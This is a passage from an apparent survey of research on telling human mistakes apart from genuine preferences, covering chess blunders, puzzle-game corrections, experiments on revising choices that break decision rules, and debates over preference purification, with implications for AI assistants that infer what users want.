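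Players also took a long time to understand what they had seen. An average of 91 actions passed between the first time a rule took effect and the first sign that the player had understood it, in cases where the researchers could date both. An observer who assumed that players knew every rule they had already seen in the game would therefore overestimate what they knew. If a player kept taking a long route because they hadn't understood a shortcut, this observer might conclude that they preferred the longer route.

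### The games that were left out

The high correction rates come partly from the choice of games. Liu and colleagues analysed only games that the player completed, which requires recovering from most of the errors that block progress. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* indicates how much this selection could matter. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested people in person on the same 25 games and paid them an extra $5 for each one they solved. Participants succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts (42%), and 10 of the 12 people who played one of the games failed to solve it.

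The two studies had different time limits and payment, so the online success rate may have differed. If it was similar, the think-aloud dataset is missing most attempts, and the missing ones are the most likely to contain uncorrected errors. ARC Prize has released its recordings of unsuccessful games as well, but without speech to show what the players were thinking.

Talking may also have changed how people played. The instructions said that detailed commentary mattered more than speed, which could have made players more deliberate and reduced slips, or distracted them and caused more. Another limitation is that the games were unfamiliar. Someone making coffee in their own kitchen already knows what the kettle does, so exploration should account for far less of their behavior than it did in these games.

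### People following instructions

Researchers can learn a person's aim from a recipe or repair manual. Loginova and Keller took 50 first-person recordings of people carrying out 17 everyday tasks, such as making a latte or fitting a bicycle wheel, and added mistakes to them. Their program chooses a step, then omits it, replaces it, swaps it with another, inserts an extra step or has the person do the right step incorrectly. They used psychological research to set where errors are likely to occur. For example, the relative error rates for the early, middle and late parts of a task are 0.10, 0.19 and 0.14.

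The program also chooses at random whether the person notices each mistake and acts on it, and makes noticing less likely when a step is demanding. A language model then rewrites the procedure, a checking stage repairs anything physically impossible, and video generators produce the altered clips. The finished set has 102 mistakes and 27 corrections. The correction rate is much lower than in the puzzle games, but it isn't evidence of how often people correct their mistakes, because the researchers set the probabilities by hand.

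The program's five types of mistake describe how the recording departs from the instructions, and they are only loosely related to why it does. Loginova and Keller associate doing a step wrongly with slips, but they attribute many missing steps to lapses of memory. A person might also skip a step because they thought it was unnecessary.

In one of their examples, the recipe calls for a cucumber, but the program has the person take a bell pepper from the refrigerator instead. To keep the video coherent, it also changes the later steps, so the person washes the pepper, chops it and adds it to the bowl. An observer who has the recipe can see that this is a substitution, but one who has only the recording sees someone competently preparing a bell pepper and would naturally conclude that they wanted one.

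The researchers also audited four existing video datasets whose makers had labelled mistakes. Five people rated 25 videos from each, with the labelled mistakes marked and an error-free version alongside. They judged that 51% to 74% of the marked deviations, depending on the dataset, were real mistakes and that the rest were harmless variations. The figure for the new videos was 89%. Agreement between raters on this question was mostly high, so the low figures seem to reflect what each dataset counts as a mistake more than careless rating. In one dataset of toy assembly, for instance, removing a wrongly attached part is a sensible repair but also a departure from the reference procedure. An AI trained on labels like these could learn to treat a person's own way of doing things as an error.

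The new videos did less well on realism. Raters judged how plausible it was that a real person would make each mistake. The new videos averaged 3.41 out of 5, while three of the four older datasets scored about 3.7. Loginova and Keller describe their mistakes as approximations of human behaviour, and have not yet tested whether training on them helps a system detect real mistakes.

### Chess endgames

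Chess provides millions of unstaged decisions, and its rules define the aim. Computers have solved every position with six or fewer pieces, so researchers can look up whether a move preserves the best result the player could force. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) counts a move as a blunder if it worsens that result. The study covers 24.6 million positions from online amateur games and 880,000 from international tournaments.

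The number of ways to go wrong turned out to be a better predictor of blunders than the player's skill or the time left. If $b$ of the $n$ legal moves are blunders, players blunder at a rate of roughly

$$\frac{b}{c\,(n-b) + b},$$

where $c$ is how many times likelier a player is to choose any given sound move than any given blunder. The best fit is about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. When 6 of 20 moves are blunders, the formula gives amateurs a blunder rate of 2.8%. When 18 of 20 are, it gives them 38% and tournament players 8%. A strong player in a dangerous position can therefore be more likely to err than a weak player in a safe one.

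This formula is the Boltzmann model with every sound move worth 1 and every blunder worth 0. $\beta$ then equals $\ln c$, which is about 2.7 for the amateurs and 4.6 for the tournament players. Because the players' aim is known, researchers can measure $\beta$ instead of assuming it.

The same data contain errors that this model can't explain. A higher $\beta$ should mean fewer blunders in every position, but Anderson and colleagues found that stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones in several of the most common positions. In the examples they give, the player had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so giving up the win gained nothing. An observer who trusted stronger players' choices more would conclude that these players preferred a draw. These errors look like a bias that players acquire as they improve, although the paper doesn't identify its cause.

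Some positions are also harder to judge than others. Salant and Spenkuch (2024), in *Complexity and Satisficing*, studied about 227 million endgame choices by some 237,000 experienced players on the website Lichess. Each choice included at least one winning move and at least one that gave up the win. Players chose wrongly 6% of the time, about a quarter of the rate expected from random moves. Mistakes were more common when the winning moves were more complex, either because checkmate was further off or the opponent had more possible replies. The Boltzmann formula with a fixed $\beta$ leaves this out, since it makes two winning moves equally likely even if one is harder to recognise.

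The researchers then tested whether players compare several moves and play the one that looks best, or consider moves one at a time and play the first that looks good enough, which economists call *satisficing*. The two methods lead to different choices when one of several winning moves becomes harder to judge. If players compare moves, their estimate of that move becomes more erratic, so it more often looks better than the other winning moves, and they choose the others less. If players satisfice, they pass over that move more often and choose the others more. In the data, players chose the others more, and Salant and Spenkuch could statistically reject comparison for more than 80% of players with at least 1,000 recorded choices. They could learn this much about the planner because they took the reward as known.

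Earlier moves also help predict a player's next one. In *Otter*, Kumar S (2026) trained a model to predict people's moves in online games. Giving it the last 20 moves as well as the current position raised its accuracy by 5.2 percentage points, and adding clock information raised it by a further 2.4 points, to 55%. Part of this gain probably comes from players' habits and plans, so it doesn't show that one error leads to another. But it is evidence against treating every choice as an independent draw that depends only on the current position.

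Chess records reveal little about what kind of error a player made. A table of solved positions can show that a move loses, but not whether the player misjudged the position or dropped the piece on the wrong square by accident. Exploration should be rare in Salant and Spenkuch's data, because they excluded the first 1,000 moves each player made in winning endgame positions.

Researchers must partly assume even a chess player's aim. Players may prefer quick wins, and would then favour moves close to checkmate for their speed as well as their simplicity. Salant and Spenkuch therefore also tested positions in which every win was more than fifty moves away, where players would struggle to tell which was fastest. Anderson and colleagues point out that two moves can both preserve a draw while one gives the opponent many more chances to go wrong. Their definition of a blunder leaves out this difference.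 A parent who deliberately lets a child escape with a draw has also blundered by that definition, despite making no mistake.

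## Whether people call their own choices mistakes

The rules of chess define winning, so researchers can identify a blunder without asking the player. Most choices have no such rules, and the obvious person to ask is the chooser. One proposal is to count a choice as a mistake if the person would reject it on reflection.

The statistician Leonard Savage once judged one of his own choices to be a mistake. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes his answers to two questions now known as the Allais paradox. The first question offered a choice between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Savage preferred the certain money. The second offered a choice between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000, and he preferred the chance at the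 larger prize.

Many people give the same two answers, but no reward function explains both if the person is maximising its average value. Let nothing be worth 0, the smaller prize 1 and the larger prize *u*. The first answer requires

$$1 > 0.10u + 0.89, \quad\text{so}\quad 0.10u < 0.11,$$

while the second requires 0.10*u* to be greater than 0.11. An observer who wants to describe Savage with a reward function has to treat at least one answer as a mistake.

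Savage then imagined drawing one of 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question, certain money | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| First question, gamble | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Second question, 11% chance | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Second question, 10% chance | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Within each question, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option Savage takes. Without them, the two questions are identical. The rule that people should ignore such shared parts is called *independence*. Savage accepted this rule. He decided that he would rather have $500,000 than a 10 in 11 chance of the larger prize, so he reversed his second answer and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

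### Influences a person disowns

In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong proposes an AI that starts with the preferences a person's behaviour reveals and corrects them for bias, but counts something as a bias only if the person endorses calling it one. A bias might be an influence the person doesn't want, such as a prejudice or a passing worry, or a failure to meet a standard they want their decisions to meet, such as sticking to a plan from one day to the next. Putting off work, for example, is a bias if the person wishes they didn't do it, but not if they are content to.

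The definition would probably settle the case of the keyboard buyer, whose offers rose with the last digits of their social security number. Few people would want those digits to affect what they pay. Trusting the buyer's opinion is still a normative assumption, but a fairly natural one.

Standards also have exceptions. Armstrong retells a joke about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie when the choice is apple or blueberry. The waitress comes back to say there is also cherry, and he replies that in that case he'll have blueberry. This breaks a rule called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, under which an extra option he doesn't want should not change his choice between the other two.

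Armstrong's second example is an exception to that rule, which most people would otherwise be happy to follow. A guest who doesn't want to look greedy takes the second-largest slice of cake. Offered a large, a medium and a small slice, the guest takes the medium one. If someone else has already taken the large slice, the guest takes the small one. The large slice changes the guest's choice between the other two, but the guest has no reason to call that a mistake. Armstrong would therefore let people's views about when a standard applies override the standard itself. He admits that people know their own standards only roughly, and that it isn't clear how much weight a standard should have against the desires it overrules.

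### Choosing a rule, then breaking it

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether people regard their own choices as mistakes when those choices break rules like these. They define a mistake as a violation that the person would not keep after understanding what the rule and the choices imply. Their laboratory experiment had three stages and 110 participants, mostly Ohio State University students.

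1. **Choosing rules.** Participants saw six rules, drawn as diagrams in which coloured circles stood for lotteries with prizes of up to $30. One was *transitivity*, which requires someone who chooses tea over coffee and coffee over juice to choose tea over juice. For each rule, participants decided whether the experimenters should apply it on their behalf or leave them to choose for themselves.
2. **Choosing lotteries.** Participants made 33 choices between lotteries that the researchers had picked because earlier experiments found that people often break the rules on them.
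3. **Resolving conflicts.** Whenever a participant's choices broke a rule they had adopted, the screen showed the rule and the choices together. The participant could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or leave everything alone.

Any decision from any stage could determine the participant's payment, so they had a reason to take each one seriously.

People might adopt a rule just because an experimenter offered it, or to save themselves a decision. To measure this, Nielsen and Rehbeck included a *control rule* for each real one, with the conclusion reversed. Under the control for transitivity, someone who chooses tea over coffee and coffee over juice would choose juice over tea. If people were adopting rules for these reasons, they should have adopted the controls too.

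Participants adopted the real rules about 85% of the time and the control rules about 10% of the time. But adopting a rule didn't help them follow it. They broke the rules they had adopted on 30% of the relevant choices and the ones they had declined on 24%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the third stage, participants faced 468 conflicts between their choices and real rules. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of these conflicts, gave up the rule in 13% and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. With the control rules, they gave up the rule more often (35%) than they changed their choices (20%). Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that about half of the violations were mistakes by the participants' own standards, but they warn against assuming the same of violations in general.

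Participants may have left some conflicts unresolved because they were tired. In another version of the experiment, declining a rule cost $1, so participants adopted more rules and faced more conflicts. They left 33% of the first conflicts unresolved and 65% of the last.

### Which rules people come back to

The overall figures don't show the large differences between rules. The table gives the share of conflicts in which people changed their choices to fit the rule.

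| Rule | What it requires | Real rule | Control rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | An extra option doesn't change the choice between the others | 78% of 63 | 14% of 42 |
| Transitivity | Choosing A over B and B over C means choosing A over C | 66% of 41 | 0% of 22 |
| Consistency | Choosing A over B once means always doing so | 79% of 52 | 43% of 7 |
| Branch independence | Swapping one shared part of two lotteries for another doesn't change the choice | 55% of 22 | 25% of 8 |
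| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change the choice | 34% of 96 | 24% of 29 |
| Dominance | A lottery with a better chance of reaching every amount wins | 29% of 194 | 44% of 16 |

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed these data. The original test had treated every conflict as independent, although many came from the same people, and had given more weight to rules tested by more of the lotteries. After correcting for both problems, Bayle and colleagues found that people favoured the real rule over its control only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. The difference was not statistically significant for the other four rules.

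That evidence is stronger for some of the four rules than for others. Participants had so few conflicts with the control rules for consistency and branch independence that the comparison could have missed a large difference. For independence, Nielsen and Rehbeck had also run an online experiment with 500 people. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of 471 conflicts and to fit its reverse in 31% of 216, so a large difference is unlikely.

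Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans, which tested only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. People who had adopted and broken the rule corrected an average of 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the control rule. Laboratory participants in the original experiment had also corrected more violations of the rule than of the control rule, but their rates on the same measure were higher, at 71% and 17%.

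Part of the drop may be due to inattention. In the new sample, 78% of people adopted the rule and 51% adopted its reverse, so at least 29% adopted both. The choices these people left unchanged probably don't all reflect their considered views. An assistant that asks a distracted user to confirm a purchase faces the same problem.

### Keeping the choice after hearing the arguments

Another approach gives people arguments instead of abstract rules. Slovic and Tversky did this in 1974 with 29 people, using the Allais gambles, and few changed their answers. Humphrey and Kruse repeated this in 2024 and 2025 with larger samples and real payments, and violations again persisted. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2024) reports that Humphrey and Kruse's 2024 study found a systematic pattern of violations that appeared only after people had read the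 arguments. If violations came only from failing to see the point of the rule, explaining it should have made them rarer.

A later version of the same paper, by Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), reports an experiment in Bonn that adapted Nielsen and Rehbeck's design. The researchers left out the control rules because they suspected these had made the real rules look good by comparison. They also let participants revisit every relevant choice, including those that followed the rules, and chose lotteries where people might have a reason to break the rules.

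One such reason is wanting to avoid regret. In this invented example, the roll of a die decides the prize.

| | Roll of 1 or 2 | Roll of 3 or 4 | Roll of 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | €30 | €20 | €10 |
| Lottery B | €20 | €10 | €30 |
| Lottery C | €10 | €30 | €20 |

Compared with B, A pays €10 more on four of the six rolls and €20 less on the other two. Someone who would hate missing out on €20 more than twice as much as missing out on €10 chooses B. For the same reason, they choose C over B and A over C. These choices form a cycle, which violates transitivity, but each has the same sensible-sounding motive. Critics might answer that this person would pay a few cents to swap A for B, B for C and C for A, and end up with A again and less money. The person could reply that they would notice this after one round of swaps.

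Herweg and colleagues count a violation as a mistake if the person later changes their choices to fit the rule and ends up endorsing it, and as intentional if the person keeps violating the rule and ends up not endorsing it. Among the 237 people in the main experiment, about 70% of the violations that fit either definition were intentional. For transitivity, the figure was 73%, although people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment had mostly corrected violations of that rule.

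The definition of "intentional" makes this result less striking than it sounds. Someone who declined the rule at the start, broke it without noticing and then changed nothing would count as an intentional violator. Declining a rule is also weak evidence of rejecting it, since some people like to choose for themselves. Only 29% of the intentional violations involved a changed answer about the rule. Among people who had endorsed a rule at the start, the intentional share was about 30 percentage points lower for every rule, and under half for transitivity.

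Leaving those people out has the opposite problem, because anyone who rejected a rule from the start is then not counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck's figures have this gap. The two studies therefore disagree about both what people do and how to interpret someone who does nothing.

### Rejecting the rule or missing the violation

People who keep choices that break a rule may reject the rule, or they may not see that they have broken it. Bayle and colleagues offer both explanations. They read the evidence on independence as a rejection of the rule, but also point out that independence, branch independence and dominance are the three rules that involve combining lotteries, which people find hard. Consistency doesn't fit the second explanation, since it is arguably the simplest rule, but few people adopted its control.

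Nielsen and Rehbeck's results for dominance are better explained by people not noticing that they had broken the rule. Few people would knowingly accept a worse chance of winning money. In the study, 90% of participants adopted the rule, and 85% of those broke it at least once. They left nearly half of these conflicts unresolved. Herweg and colleagues think the layout encouraged people to compare the lotteries line by line, which made the worse one look better. When Herweg and colleagues used the same layout for their own lotteries, in which the better option was easy to spot, none of the 112 participants chose the worse one.

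They got a very different result when the display showed what each lottery would pay for the same random number. In this format, 52% of people broke the rule at least once. Two lotteries each offered a 20% chance of €30, but the first also offered a 42% chance of €9 and the second only a 38% chance. The first is better, but the display split the second lottery's 38% into separate columns of 18% and 20%, so people had to add them up to see this. The display also showed that the first lottery would sometimes pay nothing when the second paid €30. The display therefore gave people a reason to break the rule and also made the violation harder to notice, and we can't tell from the violation rate how much each effect contributed.

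Rejection of the rule is a more plausible explanation for violations of independence, because they persist after people have heard the arguments. Nielsen and Rehbeck's online participants also took a test of whether they stop to check an intuitive answer. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of conflicts and gave up the rule in 17%. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% and gave up the rule in 30%. If people kept their choices mainly because they had not thought hard enough, the better scorers should have been more likely to change their choices to fit the rule.

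Still, the laboratory participants gave up independence in only 16% of conflicts and left 47% unresolved. Someone who had rejected the rule had a reason to give it up, because otherwise the experimenters might use it to help determine their payment. Many of these people probably hadn't decided whether they accepted the rule.

### Whether there is a true preference to find

Both explanations assume that people have a settled preference, which the choice either expressed or missed. Infante and colleagues doubt this. They describe an experiment in which students who had to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were given the mug and asked about selling it wanted $7.12. Being told that the mug is already yours is a poor reason to more than double its value, so something seems to have gone wrong, but that doesn't show whether $7.12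 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

In such cases, many economists try to work out what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues call this *preference purification*. They argue that it treats each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants. Psychologists have explanations for the distortions, but nobody has explained how the inner agent would get its consistent preferences.

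Infante and colleagues' main argument is a thought experiment about Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. SuperReasoner is a copy of Joe with none of his limitations. He knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, and he could resist either. Suppose these facts don't settle which is better, because there is no formula for how much health a given amount of pleasure is worth. SuperReasoner still has Joe's feelings, so he is drawn to whichever is more prominent. Infante and colleagues can find no principle of good reasoning that he would break by taking it. If SuperReasoner is free of error and his choice still depends on the display, removing Joe's errors won't reveal a fixed preference between cake and fruit.

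If a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking, and there would be no reason to think that Joe had held it all along. Infante and colleagues see Savage's correction the same way. Savage resolved the conflict by asking himself a third question and trusting the answer, but he could equally have satisfied independence by trusting his liking for the larger prize and reversing his *first* answer.

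Infante and colleagues accept that people make mistakes, as households often do when confusing tariffs lead them to pay more than they need to for identical energy. This is an easy case because the tariffs can be ranked by price, whatever anyone thinks of them. The researchers also accept that a doctor who must decide for an unconscious patient might remove inconsistencies from the patient's survey answers to get a usable model, provided the doctor doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted.

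Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, apply similar doubts to AI. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, which may have no common scale, and that a rational person need not maximise expected utility. If so, violating the independence axiom is not in itself evidence of a mistake. They propose that an AI system follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate and agree on those standards. A good assistant might tell Joe his options and let him choose, without first working out which he would want if he were perfectly rational.

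Defenders of purification reply that it doesn't require an inner agent, a second and more rational person inside the chooser. For example, someone who wants to stay healthy may know that sugar binges are bad for her and regret every one. Nearly all her goals, beliefs and regrets count against the binges, so bringing the binges into line with them changes very little. Infante and colleagues had treated the philosopher Daniel Hausman as a leading defender of purification, but in *On the Econ within* (2016) they acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. The reply works well for the binges, but it doesn't help with the mug or with Savage's gambles, where changing either answer would restore consistency equally well.

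Standards for how assistants should behave also can't fully replace inference about what people want. An assistant that has agreed to respect its user's choices still has to decide whether the commuter who turned back at the bus stop has changed plans or forgotten a pass.

The revision experiments support the defenders on one point. When people revised conflicting choices, they clearly favoured the real rule over its reverse for irrelevant alternatives and, in the laboratory, for transitivity. If they had regarded their conflicting choices as equally acceptable, they should have had no more reason to move towards the rule than towards its reverse. So people hold some standards that they will apply against their own choices. Armstrong's definition of bias needs only some such standards, because a person can disown an influence without having a complete ranking of everything they might want.

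But a rule shows only that two choices conflict, not which one is wrong. When someone changes one, they may be recovering a preference they already had or forming one for the first time. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants said that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and that they had changed them all to follow the rule. That sounds more like someone using a rule to settle an open question than someone correcting a slip. If people were recovering existing preferences, they should revise their choices the same way however an experimenter presents the conflict. Neither Nielsen and Rehbeck nor Herweg and colleagues designed their experiments to test this.

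The difference matters for an AI that asks people which of their choices they stand by. Armstrong worries that the AI could influence their answers through the questions it chooses, and suggests that it learn from behaviour it couldn't have affected, such as the person's actions over the past year. This would protect a preference the person already had. It would help less with Joe, whose choices over the past year depended on how the cafeteria arranged its counter.

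## Indirect signs of error: comprehension, confidence, matched tasks and response times

Asking people which of their choices they stand by may change their minds. An AI could instead look for signs that tend to accompany mistakes, such as misunderstanding the options, feeling unsure, doing the same thing in a similar task where it was plainly wrong, or taking a long time to decide.

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, tested the first three signs with over 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They call a choice *improvable* if someone with the chooser's information and aims, but a perfect ability to work out the best option, would choose differently. The term covers more than mistakes. A shopper who grabs the first acceptable jam to save time may be acting sensibly, but an assistant with time to spare could still find them a better one.

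If a test shows that a choice is improvable, the observer should leave that choice out when inferring what the person wants. If it doesn't, the choice may still be improvable for a reason the test can't detect. Bernheim and colleagues worry more about false alarms than about misses, because a second test can catch a miss, but a false alarm discards a real preference.

### Where a choice can go wrong

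People may overlook an option or have false beliefs about what it leads to. They may judge the consequences by a standard that isn't really theirs. Or they may understand the options, judge them by their own standard and still fail to pick the best one.

Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone can prove an error in the standard itself. Suppose a critic claims that people who drink a lot of sugary drinks give too little weight to their health. The critic could show that the drinkers never think about their health, underestimate the risks, or don't realise how illness would affect their lives, but these are all misunderstandings rather than errors in the standard. If someone knows all this and still thinks the drinks are worth it, the critic has no further fact to offer. A smoker's wish to quit is some evidence of the smoker's own standard, but only if the observer has already decided to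 trust the wish more than the smoking.

Failing to pick the best option is easier to define but often hard to detect. For example, a diner might save effort by reading only half the menu and miss the best dish, but would still pass a test of whether they understood the dishes.

### Two patterns in small gambles

The main experiments concern two patterns that economists have long argued about. One is *small-stakes risk aversion*, a preference for certain money over gambles that pay slightly more on average, even when only a few dollars are at stake. In one task, people chose between $23 for certain and an 80% chance of $30, which is worth $24 on average. In a companion task, the certain amount was $25. Someone who cared only about the average would gamble in the first task and take the certain money in the second, so choosing the safe option more than half the time across such pairs indicates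 risk aversion.

The other pattern is the *common ratio effect*. Suppose both chances in the first task shrink to a fifth of their size, so that the choice is between a 20% chance of $23 and a 16% chance of $30. If $u$ is the value of a prize and winning nothing is worth 0, someone who maximises average value prefers the $23 in the original task when

$$u(23) > 0.8\,u(30),$$

and in the new one when $0.2\,u(23) > 0.16\,u(30)$, which is the same condition. Yet many people take the certain $23 in the first and gamble on the $30 in the second. This breaks the independence rule that Savage accepted.

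### Did the person understand the task?

Bernheim and colleagues described each gamble as a bag of coloured tickets. Before each choice, some participants filled in a table with the chance of drawing each colour and the amount it would pay. When one option was certain money, these participants took it 74% of the time. When both options had smaller chances of paying out, they chose the safer one 15 percentage points less often.

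They filled in 11% of the tables incorrectly. If misunderstanding caused the two patterns, the patterns should have been stronger in those cases, but they were weaker. By this test, neither pattern is a mistake.

To find out how many mistakes the test misses, the researchers made riskless versions of the gambles, which had a right answer because every ticket in a bag paid the same. For instance, the 80% chance of $30 became a certain payment written as 0.8 × $30, so participants only had to pick the larger amount. Participants picked the smaller amount 11% of the time, and in about a quarter of these cases they had filled in the table correctly.

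Some of these people may not have trusted their own arithmetic. When one amount was a plain number and the other a formula, 68% of the errors people made after completing the table correctly favoured the plain number. The test probably misses more in real gambles, where there is more to understand than two fixed amounts. It is also hard to extend because people care about different things, so someone who ignores a gamble's average payout hasn't necessarily misunderstood anything.

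### How sure was the person?

Asking people how confident they are could reveal any kind of error they are aware of. Low confidence might be a useful warning, but high confidence is weak evidence that a choice is right, since people are often sure of things that are false. Participants rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. The table compares choices rated below 50 with the rest and also shows the results of the first test.

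| Choices between gambles | Share of choices | Safe option chosen | Common ratio effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table correct | 89% | 75% | 15 points |
| Table incorrect | 11% | 67% | 8 points |
| Confidence of 50 or more | 89% | 78% | 19 points |
| Confidence below 50 | 11% | 43% | −15 points |

People who chose the certain money tended to be confident in their choice. If low confidence is a sign of a mistake, then not showing the two patterns is the mistake.

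A simpler explanation is that people were unsure whether they would win. To investigate, Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 new participants to rate eight possible reasons for their less confident choices, and illustrated each reason with a story about a man choosing between two social events.

| Reasons to think the choice could be better | Other reasons for feeling unsure |
|---|---|
| I may have misunderstood the options | There is no single right way to weigh what I want |
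| I may have misapplied my own criteria | I don't know how the outcome will feel |
| I didn't think through what I want | The option I chose may turn out badly |
| I used a shortcut that may have misled me | The options are almost equally good |

For gambles, people gave the top rating to a reason from the left-hand column in 22% of cases and to one from the right-hand column in 87% (they could rate several reasons equally). The most common top-rated reason, in half of all cases, was that the chosen option might turn out badly. For the riskless tasks, people gave the top rating to a reason from the left-hand column in 52% of cases, and confidence was a good guide to whether they had picked the larger amount. So the same rating means different things in different kinds of task.

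A more precise question might help. *Note on When are Decisions Improvable*, a response to the study, quotes a check on whether people understand that they are being asked how certain they are of having made their best decision, not of receiving the lottery money. Bernheim and colleagues had also given 349 people a more precise question with a comprehension check. The share of gambles with a top-rated reason from the left-hand column rose to 38%, but one of the other reasons was still top-rated in 81%.

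People's accounts of why they feel unsure may also be wrong. In the first of these studies, 83% of participants matched at least three of four invented cases to the right reason, which suggests that most understood the categories but doesn't show that they could identify their own reasons. But an observer who distrusts these accounts altogether can't tell what a low rating means.

### Does the same pattern appear where it is plainly wrong?

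Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked people to put a price on sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 boxes containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box picked at random. In the *deterministic mirror* version, they would receive the average of all the boxes, which is $22.50 for certain in this example. Any other price for the mirror is an error that attitudes to risk cannot explain.

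People tend to overprice a small chance of winning and underprice a large one, and show the opposite attitudes to risk when they stand to lose money. Prospect theory, the best-known account of such choices, describes this *fourfold pattern* by assuming that people give small probabilities too much weight. Oprea found that the pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, although mirrors involve no probabilities. People who departed further from the average in lotteries also tended to do so in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.68. Three-quarters of participants said they used the same or mostly similar strategies for both.

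Oprea concludes that much of what looks like a taste for or against risk is a systematic mistake. He thinks people use rough shortcuts, even when there is no risk, because combining many amounts into a single value takes effort. Using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference, which suggests that hard arithmetic wasn't the cause.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity Comment*, reanalysed the data and attributed the original result to participants' confusion. They found that 75% of participants made errors on the comprehension questions. The other 25% largely priced mirrors correctly and showed the usual pattern only for lotteries.

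Simonsohn explains on the blog Data Colada how careless answers can imitate the pattern. Suppose 70% of people price every mirror correctly and the rest pick a number at random between $0 and $25, which averages $12.50. The mean prices for mirrors worth $2.50 and $22.50 are then

$$0.7 \times 2.50 + 0.3 \times 12.50 = 5.50$$

and

$$0.7 \times 22.50 + 0.3 \times 12.50 = 19.50.$$

The group seems to overprice the first and underprice the second, even though nobody has weighted a probability. People who answer carelessly in one version probably do so in the other too, which would also make answers to the two versions correlate. Carelessness or confusion was common in Oprea's data. About 21% of participants gave incoherent prices, such as paying less for a 90% chance of $25 than for a 10% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

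Oprea argues in *Reply to Data Colada* that excluding people who made comprehension errors changes the results less than a comparison of medians suggests. The remaining errors in mirrors are still strongly skewed in the usual direction.

### Riskless tasks that people take for gambles

Bernheim and colleagues' riskless tasks give more direct evidence. Each of the two amounts was the larger half the time, so someone who always picked the larger would choose the counterpart of the safe option 50% of the time and show no common ratio effect. Random answers would also pull the results towards 50% here, so carelessness alone can't create one.

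| Version of the experiment | Gambles: safe option | Gambles: common ratio effect | Riskless: "safe" option | Riskless: "common ratio effect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No table before choosing | 76% | 17 points | 64% | 14 points |
| Table before each choice | 74% | 15 points | 55% | 6 points |
| Reminder that there is no risk | 77% | 14 points | 56% | 8 points |
| Oprea's format | 78% | 14 points | 60% | 4 points |
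| Oprea's format, with reminder | 76% | 10 points | 53% | 2 points |

In the first row, the riskless tasks seem to support Oprea. But when the researchers made the absence of risk harder to overlook, the pattern nearly disappeared from the riskless tasks and remained in the gambles.

In the tables they filled in, participants described at least one option as risky in 12% of riskless tasks. In those tasks, they chose the "safe" option 71% of the time and showed a "common ratio effect" of 23 points, compared with 53% and 4 points in the other riskless tasks. Much of the match therefore came from people who mistook a riskless task for a gamble and chose accordingly, which is not evidence that their choices between real gambles were mistaken.

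Oprea replied that people who fail comprehension questions may be inattentive and take the same shortcuts with gambles as with riskless payments. If so, people who made no errors should also show weaker patterns in real gambles. In Bernheim and colleagues' data, they showed slightly stronger ones. Oprea found somewhat the opposite in his own data, so this point remains in dispute.

Participants also appear to have approached the two kinds of task differently. After the reminders, 82% said they had done calculations for the riskless tasks, compared with 48% for the gambles. This is hard to reconcile with the similar strategies Oprea's participants reported, although his format may have made the tasks feel more alike.

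A matched task is therefore useful only if people notice how it differs from the original, which the observer has to check separately. Even then, people may behave the same way in both tasks for different reasons. In another experiment, people sometimes avoided an amount they had to calculate, as if unsure of their own result. That could look like risk aversion in a riskless task, even if risk aversion in gambles is not a mistake.

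None of this proves that the two patterns are real preferences. The comprehension test missed a quarter of the errors in tasks much simpler than a gamble.

### Why choice frequencies are not enough

Someone who chooses tea on 60 mornings out of 100 and coffee on the other 40 seems to prefer tea. But suppose that on the tea mornings they like tea only slightly more, by about 1 point, and on the coffee mornings they like coffee much more, by about 3. On average, coffee is ahead by

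$$\frac{40 \times 3 - 60 \times 1}{100} = 0.6 \text{ points}.$$

The Boltzmann model rules this out by assuming symmetric noise, so the more frequent choice is always the preferred one. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that without some assumption about the noise, one cannot tell from choice frequencies which option is better on average. It also shows that asymmetric noise can arise naturally. In its example, a person whose attitude to risk varies from day to day picks a safe payment over a long shot 60% of the time, even though the long shot has the higher average value.

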